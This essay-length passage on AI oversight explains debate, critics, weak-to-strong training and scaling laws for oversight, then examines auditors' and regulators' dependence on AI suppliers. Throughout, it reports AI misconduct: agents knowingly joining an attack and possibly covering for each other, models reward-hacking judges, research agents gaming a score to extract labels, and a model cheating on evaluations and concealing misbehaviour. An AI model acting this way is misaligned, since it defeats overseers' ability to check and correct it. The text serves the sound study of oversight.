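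Critics replied that this last condition is the one that matters. They argued that using a participant in the incident as the investigation's main analyst might be acceptable today but would fail badly if the models really were conspiring. One pointed out that even without a conspiracy, an analyst with a mild bias towards cooperating with other agents could mislead the investigators. Others thought that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, or that a report OpenAI could redact should not be called independent.

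The critics are right that the method offers little protection against a dishonest analyst, but their objection affects some findings more than others. METR quotes the agents' reasoning on several points, including that they knew the attack was outside their task. An analyst couldn't easily have invented those passages because the originals were in OpenAI's transcripts. METR's counts and general impressions are less secure. Its negative findings, such as that no agent tried to warn a human, are also less secure because an analyst could produce them just by leaving something out.

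The investigators' judgement was therefore independent on the points they checked and less independent elsewhere. They could hardly work unaided at this scale. If OpenAI had withdrawn its model on the second day, they could still have read excerpts and interviewed staff, but they could not have determined how many agents took part.

### Would another developer's model have helped?

METR doesn't say whether the investigators could have used models from other developers. To protect its trade secrets, OpenAI limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so it probably wouldn't have wanted to send all the transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, though it might have analyzed them less well.

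The judging experiments suggest that another leading model would have shared many of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, since Sol was one of the three models whose errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the joint-miss formula, two judges with that correlation that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong on about 4.8% of items. Replacing one of them with a small open-weight model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, lowers that to about 3.6%. The weaker model would be a slightly better second check, but the two judges would disagree on about 35% of items instead of 6%, and somebody would have to settle those disagreements.

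These figures come from comparing short responses, and a small model might be useless on a transcript of two million tokens. They also describe only unintentional mistakes. A model from another company would not have been involved in the incident, and it would be less likely to excuse the agents if Sol's leniency came from its training at OpenAI. Goel and colleagues' results make this less certain, because the judges in their study favoured any model that made mistakes similar to their own, whoever had developed it. None of these studies tested whether models from different companies would deliberately cover for each other.

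Having a second model analyse just 50 of the same transcripts could still have helped. The investigators could have looked at the events that only one model reported and learned something about what Sol was leaving out. To learn what both models missed, they would have had to read whole transcripts themselves. A person would need about 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens, so none of the three investigators could have finished one in six days.

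## Whether a weaker judge can reliably check a stronger system

METR's investigators mostly had to let AI analysts choose which parts of the transcripts for them to read. Researchers developed scalable oversight for situations like this. Its methods try to arrange the work so that a person who can't judge all of it can reach a sound verdict on the whole by judging a small part. Each method still requires the person to do something without AI.

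### AI critics

In the simplest method, one AI writes an answer, a second AI (the critic) lists possible faults in it, and a person decides whether each fault is real. The person then answers questions like "Does line 40 fail when the list is empty?", which is much easier than answering "Is anything wrong with this code?"

The person judging must be able to tell a real fault from an invented one, because a critic that learns to persuade may make faults up. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wells and others in which a critic learned to exploit an AI judge with spurious criticisms. It also cites a finding from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that, unless developers train the debaters, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

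The person must also notice any fault the critic leaves out, and people using automated aids are bad at this. And a criticism can be wrong in a way the person can't see. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reasoned in *AI safety via debate* that another AI could then criticise the criticism, and so on until the dispute reached a point the person could settle.

### A debate about eight invoices

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

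Suppose an auditor wants to know the total of eight invoices but has time to read only one. An AI called the claimant says the total is $4,100, and another called the challenger says it is $3,600. In each round, the claimant must split the disputed figure into two parts, and the challenger must say which part is wrong.

| Round | Claimant | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4 total $1,900 and 5–8 total $2,200 | 5–8 total only $1,700 |
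| 2 | Invoices 5–6 total $900 and 7–8 total $1,300 | 7–8 total only $800 |
| 3 | Invoice 7 is for $400 and invoice 8 for $900 | Invoice 8 is for only $400 |

The auditor opens invoice 8, sees $400, and declares the challenger the winner. She has checked three additions and read one invoice. With a million invoices, the debate would take twenty rounds, and she would still read only one invoice. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to check a count of the prime numbers in a range too large to search.

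If the claimant had told the truth, the challenger would have had to dispute a correct figure and would have lost. Honesty is therefore the claimant's best strategy, as long as the challenger can find any lie. The proposal depends on this assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. It holds in this example because a false total has to contain a false invoice, and the challenger has read all the invoices.

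The auditor must be able to do the additions and understand an invoice. She also needs the real invoice, since a debater could forge a copy. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. The debaters must also be real opponents, because if the challenger had quietly accepted the $4,100, the auditor would have had no dispute to settle.

Even when the process works, she knows less than she would if she had read all the invoices. After an honest claimant wins, she has checked one invoice herself and found it correct. She accepts the other seven because the challenger had a strong incentive to pick a wrong invoice but picked a correct one.

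### Lies that nobody can find

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could use a debate to get the right answer to some problems that would take astronomically long to solve directly. But this requires perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, and real debaters can't always find the lie in an opponent's argument.

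Suppose the challenger has seen a bank statement showing that the company paid only $3,600, but hasn't read the invoices. It knows the total is wrong but not which invoice is false. In each round it has to guess which half contains the false invoice, so it has a one in eight chance of finding it. With a million invoices, its chance is about one in a million, so the liar almost always wins.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates, mostly about physics, with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often deliberately build a long argument in which a few steps were false and neither side knew which. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. In their simplified example, a debater denies that RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, has any prime factors, claiming that it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims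 must be false, but the honest side would have to factor the number to say which.

The judge can't reject every long argument with no visible flaw, because many correct arguments look the same. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, one debater says a mistake is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but only if the debaters could reliably find the flaws. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments that meet this condition.

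*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

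Under these rules, the challenger with only a bank statement could give each half of the invoices a 50% chance of being correct. A claimant that also didn't know where the error was couldn't reliably show that one of these estimates was wrong. A liar would therefore gain nothing by making an argument too complicated for anyone to check.

The drawback is that some honest arguments fail too. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and fails if any step is false. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the proof has about a 90% chance of being correct. At 99% per step, that chance drops to about 37%. The verdict would depend on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which few people could detect.

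Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can find a "stable" argument, one that doesn't depend on such small differences. An honest estimator can beat a false argument on average, even an unstable one. The rules therefore favor safety, but an overseer may have to reject a true finding because nobody has a stable argument for it.

### Splitting up the task

In recursive assistance, a person splits a task that is too hard to judge whole into smaller parts and uses AI to help check each one. Someone who can't judge a 300-page safety report might ask one AI to check its statistics, another to check its sources, and a third to check whether the summary matches the chapters. If one of these parts is still too hard to judge, the person splits it again. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 version called recursive reward modelling, in which developers train models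 to predict human preferences, then use those models to give feedback to other, increasingly powerful models.

The person has to judge the smallest parts and notice if they leave something out. Barnes and Christiano expect obfuscated arguments to limit this approach too, because one flaw among thousands of parts is just as hard to find.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a version in which a model splits a question into subtasks, suggests answers to those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to a person. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The verdict of each group of three people was its most common answer.

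| Help from AI | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong on its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% correct | 36–37% correct |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% |

People did worse with either kind of help on the questions where the AI most needed correcting. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans when working alone, 84.9% when they had subtasks and 81.2% when they chose from three answers. These comparisons are observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

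The subtasks were supposed to give people the parts that the AI was unsure about. But on one set of questions, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, when an AI offered its two best answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions rather than because they overruled wrong ones.

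AI tools may protect overseers' judgement better if they provide evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. People trusted the AI more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

### Debates with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the first experiments with debate, in which one- and two-turn debates about reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan and others had better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using short stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges couldn't. In that study, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without one, according to *Lies,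 Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). More capable debaters also made judges more accurate.

These debates gave judges facts they could not have learned otherwise. When debaters had no extra information, debate did little better than letting an AI judge answer directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others. Code review is often like this second case, because the reviewer can see the whole change but cannot follow all of it.

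Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in a setup where neither side had privileged access to a text. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read three short turns from each of two Claude Opus 4.5 debaters, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI argued for one statement, true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

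The 16-point rise overstates how much the debates helped. Judges who ignored their first answers and guessed at random would have risen from 41% to 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group also probably had only 92 people, too few to show that they did better than chance after the debate. The evidence is stronger in a larger pool that includes people who later discussed the debate with others, where 61.3% were right after reading the debate.

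Debate therefore probably helps people, but these judges were still wrong about two times in five. Even those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong a quarter of the time. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. The debaters hadn't been trained to win, so the results don't show how people would cope with an AI that had learned which arguments work on them.

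### AI judges and the size of the gap

A company can't ask people to judge millions of debates, so it would probably use AI judges for most of them. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy changed little for most of the other models. Many of them probably knew the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

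To study what happens when developers train a model to win debates, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model, the judge, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of *reward hacking*, and its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

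The critic raised the model's own peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Preventing the later decline matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

But the critic could hack the judge too. In early tests, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which sometimes kept it from explaining a real fault properly. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge-hacking unless developers restrict the players.

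Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap between overseer and system. They borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, in which an overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins one time in eleven. But a generally weaker model may still be good at a particular oversight task, so the researchers also rated models separately in four games. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

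| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden villain in a social game | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but at 51.7% it was hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Success fell further in all four games as the capability gap grew.

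These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to today's models. Every player was an AI, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the researchers told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to. The more lasting result is that the outcome depends on the rules of the game. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

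Rules that make the judge's task easier may therefore help more than a slightly better judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a judge can check, instead of trying to win. This method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels examples, getting some of them wrong, and developers train a stronger model on the labels. They hope the stronger model will learn what the supervisor was trying to teach instead of copying the mistakes, and will apply it to hard cases that the supervisor never judges. In experiments, a small AI model usually stands in for the human supervisor.

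Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score).

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the best possible score is 90%, and the student reaches 81%. The student has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap.

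A human supervisor would have to label examples well enough for the model to learn the intended task. Somebody would also need correct answers to test the model with in order to calculate how much of the gap it has recovered.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given this problem to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They had to train a model with four billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using labels from a model about an eighth of its size. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

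The comparison somewhat favored the agents. They worked for 800 hours, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for seven days. They could also invent methods, while the researchers were tuning known ones. But the agents' work cost $18,000, and few research groups could buy 800 hours of skilled human work for that amount.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries, but the 97% figure may still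 be slightly too high because the agents had so many chances to fit the test.

The best method carried over well to maths, where it recovered 94% of the gap, and less well to coding, where it recovered 47%. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but worsened performance on coding. The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical report it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap, not the best one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the best method would perform on a large model.

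### Delegating the research on oversight

In this project, AI agents searched for ways to supervise AI. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic has since gone further and had Claude, working on its own, train models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception.

Such work could help safety research keep pace with the rest of AI development, but it suits some problems better than others. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems aren't as clear-cut. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, partly because an AI that hides its misbehaviour makes progress hard to measure.

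For now, Wen and colleagues can still judge the agents' work for themselves. They say they understand the agents' ideas and can check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. This understanding let them reject high-scoring entries that relied on cheating. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that people find hard to verify, which they call "alien science". They suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

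If that fails, people will be able to judge only by the score, and the agents found several ways around it that nobody had foreseen. A bad supervision method would also do more damage than an ordinary bug, because it could affect every model that developers later trained with it.

### Which methods companies use

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol. It is wrong under Shi and colleagues' definition, which includes AI critics, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI critics to review code.

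There is less evidence that AI companies use the more elaborate methods. Kenton and colleagues' debate training was a research experiment on maths problems, and Anthropic's production trial of weak-to-strong training brought no clear gain. Neither company says it relies on these methods to train or check the models it releases. But AI companies keep much of their training secret, so the lack of documentation is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

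### Is it enough to trust the procedure?

The auditor with eight invoices judges one of them independently and trusts the rules of the debate for the other seven. Jurors show similar trust when they hear no alibi and assume the defence would have presented one if it could. But that trust is reasonable only if the defence lawyer is competent and wants to win.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees for such a procedure on two error rates that an overseer would need to know: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose the first is 20%, the second is 10%, and every mistake by the person lets the false claim through. The claim then passes a round 28% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1). If the rounds are independent, it passes all four of four rounds 0.6% of the time.

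But a person who misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake every time. If the 10% are people who get every round wrong, the false claim survives about 10% of the time, however many rounds there are. A procedure can correct for occasional mistakes, but not for a judge who doesn't know enough to carry out the checks.

Someone has to check even a mathematical guarantee. The main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. A judge relying on that early version would have trusted an invalid proof, and no individual debate would have revealed the error.

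These methods therefore still need independent judgement, but they move much of it from checking individual cases to checking the procedure. That can be worthwhile, because a few experts could test a debate procedure on hundreds of cases whose answers they had worked out without AI, and thousands of less expert judges could then use it. The judges would still have to understand the points put to them, and the experts would have to keep testing the procedure as the models changed.

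People can reasonably trust a procedure when the test cases resemble the real ones and mistakes are discovered later. They have much less reason to trust it when the system is far more capable than its judges and may be trying to deceive them, which is the case scalable oversight most needs to handle. Experts can test the procedure only on questions they can answer, and a deceptive system might behave well on those easier questions.

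## Whether overseers can depend on others for tools and access

Experts who test a debate procedure need access to the AI that takes part in it, and often only the company that built the AI can provide that access. Financial auditors, regulators and AI safety evaluators all depend on others for their tools, evidence or both. This dependence matters more when the supplier has a stake in the verdict, and when the overseer would not notice if the supplier withheld something or changed the tool.

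### Auditors who rent their AI

Auditors have always tested a sample of a company's transactions because nobody could read them all. AI lets them look at every transaction. Alkan, a business journalist, reported in August 2026 that firms were rolling out AI agents to carry out audit tasks, and that EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, runs more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries through its audit platform each year. A person reading one line a second would need nearly 200,000 working years to read that many.

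Some audit firms now get their AI from companies they might be asked to audit. Fortune (2026) reported in May that KPMG would give all its employees, in 138 countries, access to Anthropic's Claude and build Claude into its own platform. PwC announced its own deal with Anthropic the same week.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has published what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and AI agents (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) says that audit firms usually can't inspect the data a language model learned from, and may not be able to see the workings of other components they buy. A supplier may also update a model after the firm has tested it.

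The FRC doesn't think this rules out using the models. It suggests that firms may need to test them more, control when updates reach their staff, and consider retesting after any update that materially changes performance. It also allows firms to review a tool's output less if the tool has done well in testing and staff know how to use it. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes the audit depend more on whether the test cases resembled the real ones.

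An AI tool can mislead an auditor even when it makes no mistake. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts. The tool does this correctly, but the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts and never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

The guidance mentions that firms could lose human expertise over time, but excludes this as a risk to the organisation because it covers only risks to the audits in which firms use the tools. The two kinds of risk are hard to separate for long, because today's trainees will be reviewing AI output in ten years.

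### Do the firms know whether their tools work?

In 2024, the FRC asked the six largest UK audit firms how they approved and monitored automated tools, which ranged from simple data analysis to machine learning. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reported that all six firms tested tools before using them widely, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Where firms did monitor tools, they mostly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage licences. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents, and some firms had never put certain older tools through the formal approval process.

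The firms may have improved since then. They were already planning to add checks for AI, and at the time they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids. Most of their audit tools also came from their own international networks or UK developers, so auditors could at least ask colleagues how a tool worked, which is harder with a language model from an outside supplier.

A firm could use a simple test to notice if such a model got worse. Suppose it kept old audit files containing 50 known errors and ran the tool on them after every update. A tool that caught 80% of errors would find about 40. If an update reduced this to 60%, the number of licences would stay the same, but the tool would find only about 30 errors, a drop that would rarely happen by chance.

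No FRC document described here reports an audit that failed because of an AI tool. This isn't very reassuring, because the firms weren't measuring the tools' effect and the regulator has barely begun to examine it. DataSnipper, which sells software to auditors, reports that an FRC official said inspections had not caught up with the use of AI, partly because they run about a year behind. The FRC planned to review eight large firms' use of generative AI later in 2026.

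The best-known AI failure at a large accounting firm involved consulting work. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report on the computer system behind welfare penalties. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted the errors, and Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model.

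This case shows that a large firm with plenty of experts can send a client AI-generated errors that a reader could find by looking up the references. The work wasn't a financial audit, which has stricter standards and more layers of review, so it is weak evidence of how often audits go wrong. Outside academics won't come across similar mistakes in an auditor's working papers, because those are confidential.

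### Pressure from the audited company

Audit firms also depend on their clients, who pay them and can replace them. In 2025, KPMG used this power over Grant Thornton, which audits KPMG's international umbrella organisation. KPMG argued that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to find another auditor, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

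Besides pointing to AI, KPMG argued that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. Most clients don't seem to be winning such cuts, since a survey published in November 2025 found that average audit fees rose in all but one of the European countries it covered. Still, the case shows how a client can push an auditor towards AI without saying how the auditor should reach its opinion. A firm that accepts a 14% fee cut has to find savings, and one that wanted to keep doing the work by hand would have to accept a lower profit or lose the client.

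Firms can save money by hiring fewer juniors. The same newspaper has reported that graduate recruitment has slowed at firms like KPMG in the UK, and that top consultancies have frozen starting salaries as AI threatens the "pyramid" of many juniors under a few partners. Firms cut recruitment for many reasons, so these reports don't prove that AI is replacing trainee auditors, but they fit the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues that employers will train fewer people for jobs they expect AI to do.

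AI also gives auditors more to sell. An AI tool that reads all of a client's transactions may notice that the client pays too much for shipping, which has nothing to do with whether its accounts are accurate but could be valuable to its managers. In November 2026, the FRC published guidance on sharing such insights. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, describes the four threats it covers:

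| Threat | How it might arise with the shipping costs |
|---|---|
| Management | The auditor's advice goes so far that it is helping to run the business |
| Self-review | The client changes its systems on the auditor's advice, and the auditor later has to audit them |
| Self-interest | The auditor uses the insight to show off its technology and win more work |
| Familiarity | The auditor offers so much unrelated advice that it seems too close to management |

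The shipping example is invented, but the FRC does warn that a client without similar technology may see an insight as a "basis for winning future work". *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes this as a warning against overhyping AI to sell more services. The guidance also covers auditors who give clients access to the technology so they can find insights themselves.

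The FRC allows auditors to tell clients what they find. Auditors must report some matters, such as serious weaknesses in a company's financial controls, and the FRC says that doing so poses no threat to independence. According to *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026), the risk is greater when an insight comes from work outside the audit. The guidance explains existing rules without adding new ones, so its effect will depend on whether firms follow it when a lucrative contract is at stake.

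These threats existed before AI, but AI makes them more common. An auditor who checks sixty invoices rarely learns anything the client would pay for, but an auditor whose tool has processed two million may know more about the client's spending than the client does.

### Who can audit Anthropic?

Auditor independence rules are harder to apply when the client also supplies the auditor's AI. The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* lists Anthropic's alliances with KPMG, Deloitte and PwC and raises the question of which large firm could still audit Anthropic. The Financial Times has revealed that Deloitte audits OpenAI, according to MY-CPE, a company that trains accountants. If OpenAI wanted to replace Deloitte, it would need a firm with the right expertise and no disqualifying ties.

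US rules generally let an audit firm buy a client's product as an ordinary customer, but forbid most joint business ventures with the client. This makes sense for office furniture or accounting software, because buying a client's chairs gives an auditor no reason to go easy on the client. It makes less sense for AI, because an AI product can shape what the auditor sees. Under a simple reading of the rule, a firm auditing Anthropic could lose its independence by selling Claude jointly with Anthropic, since that would give it a financial reason to please its client, but keep its independence while using Claude to read Anthropic's contracts and draft the audit's conclusions.

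Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has said that auditor independence rules "may not be fit for purpose", but has denied that the SEC plans to weaken them. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* reports that his office is examining whether old rules still work as private equity firms invest in accounting firms and both auditors and clients adopt AI. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* reported that the SEC would issue new guidance on conflicts of interest. According to IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, new technology partnerships may create self-interest and tempt auditors to promote a client's position.

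The SEC has reason to worry about making its rule on AI partnerships either too strict or too loose. Because there are only four very large audit firms, a strict rule could leave some technology companies with no eligible auditor. But under a loose rule, all the auditors these companies could choose from would be selling the companies' products.

### Regulators' own assistants

Regulators are adopting AI too, although they have no rivals to keep up with. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an assistant that helps its staff read, write and summarise. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels, and that its models were not trained on data submitted by the companies the FDA regulates.

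The following month, CNN reported complaints from FDA employees that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and the FDA said that staff didn't have to use it. The complaints are anecdotes, so they don't show how often Elsa was wrong or whether any mistake affected a decision about a drug. They also suggest that some staff were checking its output, since they could complain only about errors they had noticed. Making Elsa optional protects only the reviewers who distrust it enough to avoid it, and those who trust it most are the most likely to miss its errors.

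Press reports at the time said that Elsa ran on Claude. Anthropic doesn't make drugs, so it has little reason to influence the FDA's decisions about them. But if a drug company used Claude to write an application and a reviewer used it to summarise the application, the application and the summary would share the blind spots that worry Ghanem, and the model might play down the same side effect in both.

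Financial supervisors have given AI narrower jobs. The European Central Bank's supervisors use a tool called Athena to search and compare documents about banks, and another, Heimdall, to read questionnaires about people banks want to appoint as directors. A supervisor who doubts what a tool has found can open the original document, but that doesn't help with passages the tool missed.

The FRC used an AI tool to convert its review of audit firms' tools into a web page, which carries a warning that no human has verified the result and that readers should rely on the original PDF. This is a reasonable use of unchecked AI because a mistake would do little harm and anyone can compare the page with the PDF. Most of a regulator's decisions can't be checked this way, because there is no official correct version to compare them with.

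Some supervisors also depend on the institutions they supervise to do the checking. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reported that risk managers had warned that the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence. A bank's internal auditors work for the bank, so if they use AI that the bank has chosen, the bank controls both the auditors and the tools that the supervisor relies on.

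### If an AI regulator used a regulated company's model

A regulator of AI companies would face a more direct conflict. If an inspector used a company's own model, on the company's servers, to search its safety records, her questions would show the company what she suspected unless its contract and systems kept them private. The company could change the model during the inspection or stop supplying it. Even if nobody intended it, the model might also judge the company's other AI systems too leniently, as OpenAI's model seems to have done in the Hugging Face investigation.

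The inspector could solve the first two problems by running a fixed copy of the model on her agency's own computers. The third would remain, because it comes from how the company trained the model. She could switch to a rival company's model, but the agency probably regulates the rival too, and the rival might benefit from a harsh verdict. With an open-weight model, she wouldn't have to depend on either company, but the model would be less capable if the best models were closed.

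### What METR agreed to

AI safety evaluators often depend on a company for access to the system they are evaluating. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave it two versions of the model, one without the usual safeguards, and let it see the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety claims and described incidents from inside the company. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

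METR tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, beyond what the tests could reliably measure.

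METR didn't consider either number a sound measurement, so it relied on other evidence. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores from OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer. There is no sign that the scores were misleading, but METR would have had trouble telling if OpenAI had left some out.

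OpenAI also had the right to approve the text, which legally allowed it to block conclusions about risk that drew on private information. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR was also free to publish anything based only on information that is now public. Still, it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

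A company's right to block bad findings makes favourable reports less trustworthy even if no company has ever used it, because readers can't tell whether one has. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI systems have a serious problem and that evaluators find the problem in 15 of them. If they publish everything, readers see 85 favourable reports, of which 5, or 6%, are wrong. If companies block the bad news in 10 of the 15 cases and let a favourable report appear instead, readers see 95 favourable reports, of which 15, or 16%, are wrong. Readers who don't know which of these happened have to trust a favourable report less than they would if they knew that everything had been published.

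METR reduced this problem by disclosing the terms. To its credit, OpenAI approved a post that disclosed OpenAI's power to censor. It also approved the finding about cheating and a statement that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

### Adverse findings

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR replied that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

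METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Outsiders can check some claims about a released model without the company's help, but they can't do this for models that a company uses only internally.

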